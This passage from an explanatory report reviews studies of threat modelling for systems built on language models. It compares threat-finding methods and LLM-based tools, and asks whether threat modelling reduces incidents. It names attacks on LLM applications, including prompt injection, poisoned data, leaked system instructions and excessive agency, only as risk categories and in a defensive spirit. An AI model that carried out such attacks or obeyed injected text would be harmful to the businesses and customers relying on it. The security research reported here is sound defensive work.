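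### Three methods on one company's email system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three newer methods, all from 2024, to a system much like the refund agent. In this system, a small company uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments, process customer records and write market reports. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's ten categories of risk for language model applications, nine of which were relevant.

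All three methods found threats of leaked information, poisoned data and excessive use of computing resources. Two also found prompt injection. The third, which adapts STRIDE to rented AI services, did not. None of them found anything in the other five categories:

- weaknesses in software or models from suppliers
- unsafe handling of the model's output
- excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than its task needs
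- leaked system instructions
- misinformation

For the refund agent, these methods would probably have identified false customer notes as a threat but missed the unrestricted payment key. The study doesn't cover the newer frameworks for agents because it included only methods found in a June 2025 search and published at established venues. It also examines only one system and counts a broad category as covered after a single finding.

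Seven members of the company's development team rated the results, and they rated ThreatFinderAI highest. It was the only one of the three methods with its own software. One member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All the methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, which is consistent with the gap on excessive agency. The team had read a report on the methods but hadn't used them, so the ratings reflect the methods' appeal to developers and don't measure which threats the team would have found themselves. To adopt a method, they said they would want templates, short training sessions and a link to their existing work-tracking system.

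### Language models as threat modellers

Some organisations now claim that AI can do all of their threat modelling, according to the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk (OWASP, 2026). Whether the evidence supports this claim depends heavily on the measure used.

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, with Microsoft's established tool, which derives threats from STRIDE. They tested both tools on two applications made insecure on purpose for training. AzureGoat is a cloud application with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank is a banking application with 63. For each vulnerability, an expert decided whether a listed threat covered it.

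| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, best result with extra documents | 58 of 63 | not tested |

ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of 70 vulnerabilities (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA covered 53 (76%) when given only a diagram, which is a fairer comparison. Its best configurations found all ten vulnerabilities in VulnBank's AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool found none of them.

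The best result for VulnBank came from merging the output of two configurations, which covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities separately. Each covered some that the other missed, so a team that uses such a tool should run it more than once.

This design is the most direct test of recall, because the flaws certainly exist. It doesn't measure precision, since Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. A tool that printed every entry in every catalogue could score just as well and leave the team with thousands of lines to read. The test applications are also public, so GPT-5 may have seen their flaws in training, though Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications to reduce this risk. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for threat modelling of cloud systems, warns that many existing security tests may confuse memorisation with understanding.

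Results were much weaker in a comparison with human work. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with those of novices and experts, for two applications that use biometric log-in. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. The wording and structure of the prompts mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability.

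The two results may be compatible. Training applications contain well-known kinds of flaw, whereas experts may also find threats that depend on how a particular system works, such as the clerk's queue filling with claims for €201. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since 2025. The scoring could also be unfair to the tools, because it would give no credit for a valid threat that no human had listed, and because software matched the tools' threats to the human list.

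*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tests how well models label known threats, which is a narrower task than finding them. The researchers gave eight small open models six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. Larger models generally did better, but still not reliably enough for threat modelling, and extra training on security or telecoms texts didn't consistently help. Because all the models were small, the results can't show how frontier models would perform.

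In *Auspex* (2025), eight experts mostly agreed that the threat scenarios an AI assistant produced were realistic. Such ratings are a rough guide to precision, but experts who read a list of realistic threats may not notice which threats are missing.

### Does threat modelling reduce incidents?

None of the studies described here compares incidents in systems with and without threat modelling. Finding a threat reduces harm only if the team then chooses a control, builds it properly and keeps it working, so a method with excellent recall could still have no effect on incidents.

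There is some weaker evidence. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* reports that practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat analysis makes a product more secure. In *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewees at large organisations also valued threat modelling for making developers more aware of security. These are opinions from people who have invested time in the practice. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a qualitative case study of an organisation that introduced threat modelling for the first time. A study of one organisation can describe what changed but can't easily show whether threat modelling caused it. Google's pilot of STPA came closer to measuring incidents, but its count of at least four preventable ones was a judgement made in hindsight.

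A proper trial would have to be large. If 10% of products have a serious incident each year and threat modelling halves that share, researchers would need about 435 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing companies that do threat modelling with companies that don't would be easier but could mislead, because careful companies probably also test more and notice more of their incidents.

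The shop can still learn from its own incidents by checking, after each one, whether the threat model listed it and, if so, whether the planned control was in place. If 14 of the first 20 incidents were on the list, the threat model's recall for incidents would be 70%. Its recall for all real threats would probably be higher, because threats that the team listed and prevented never appear among the incidents.
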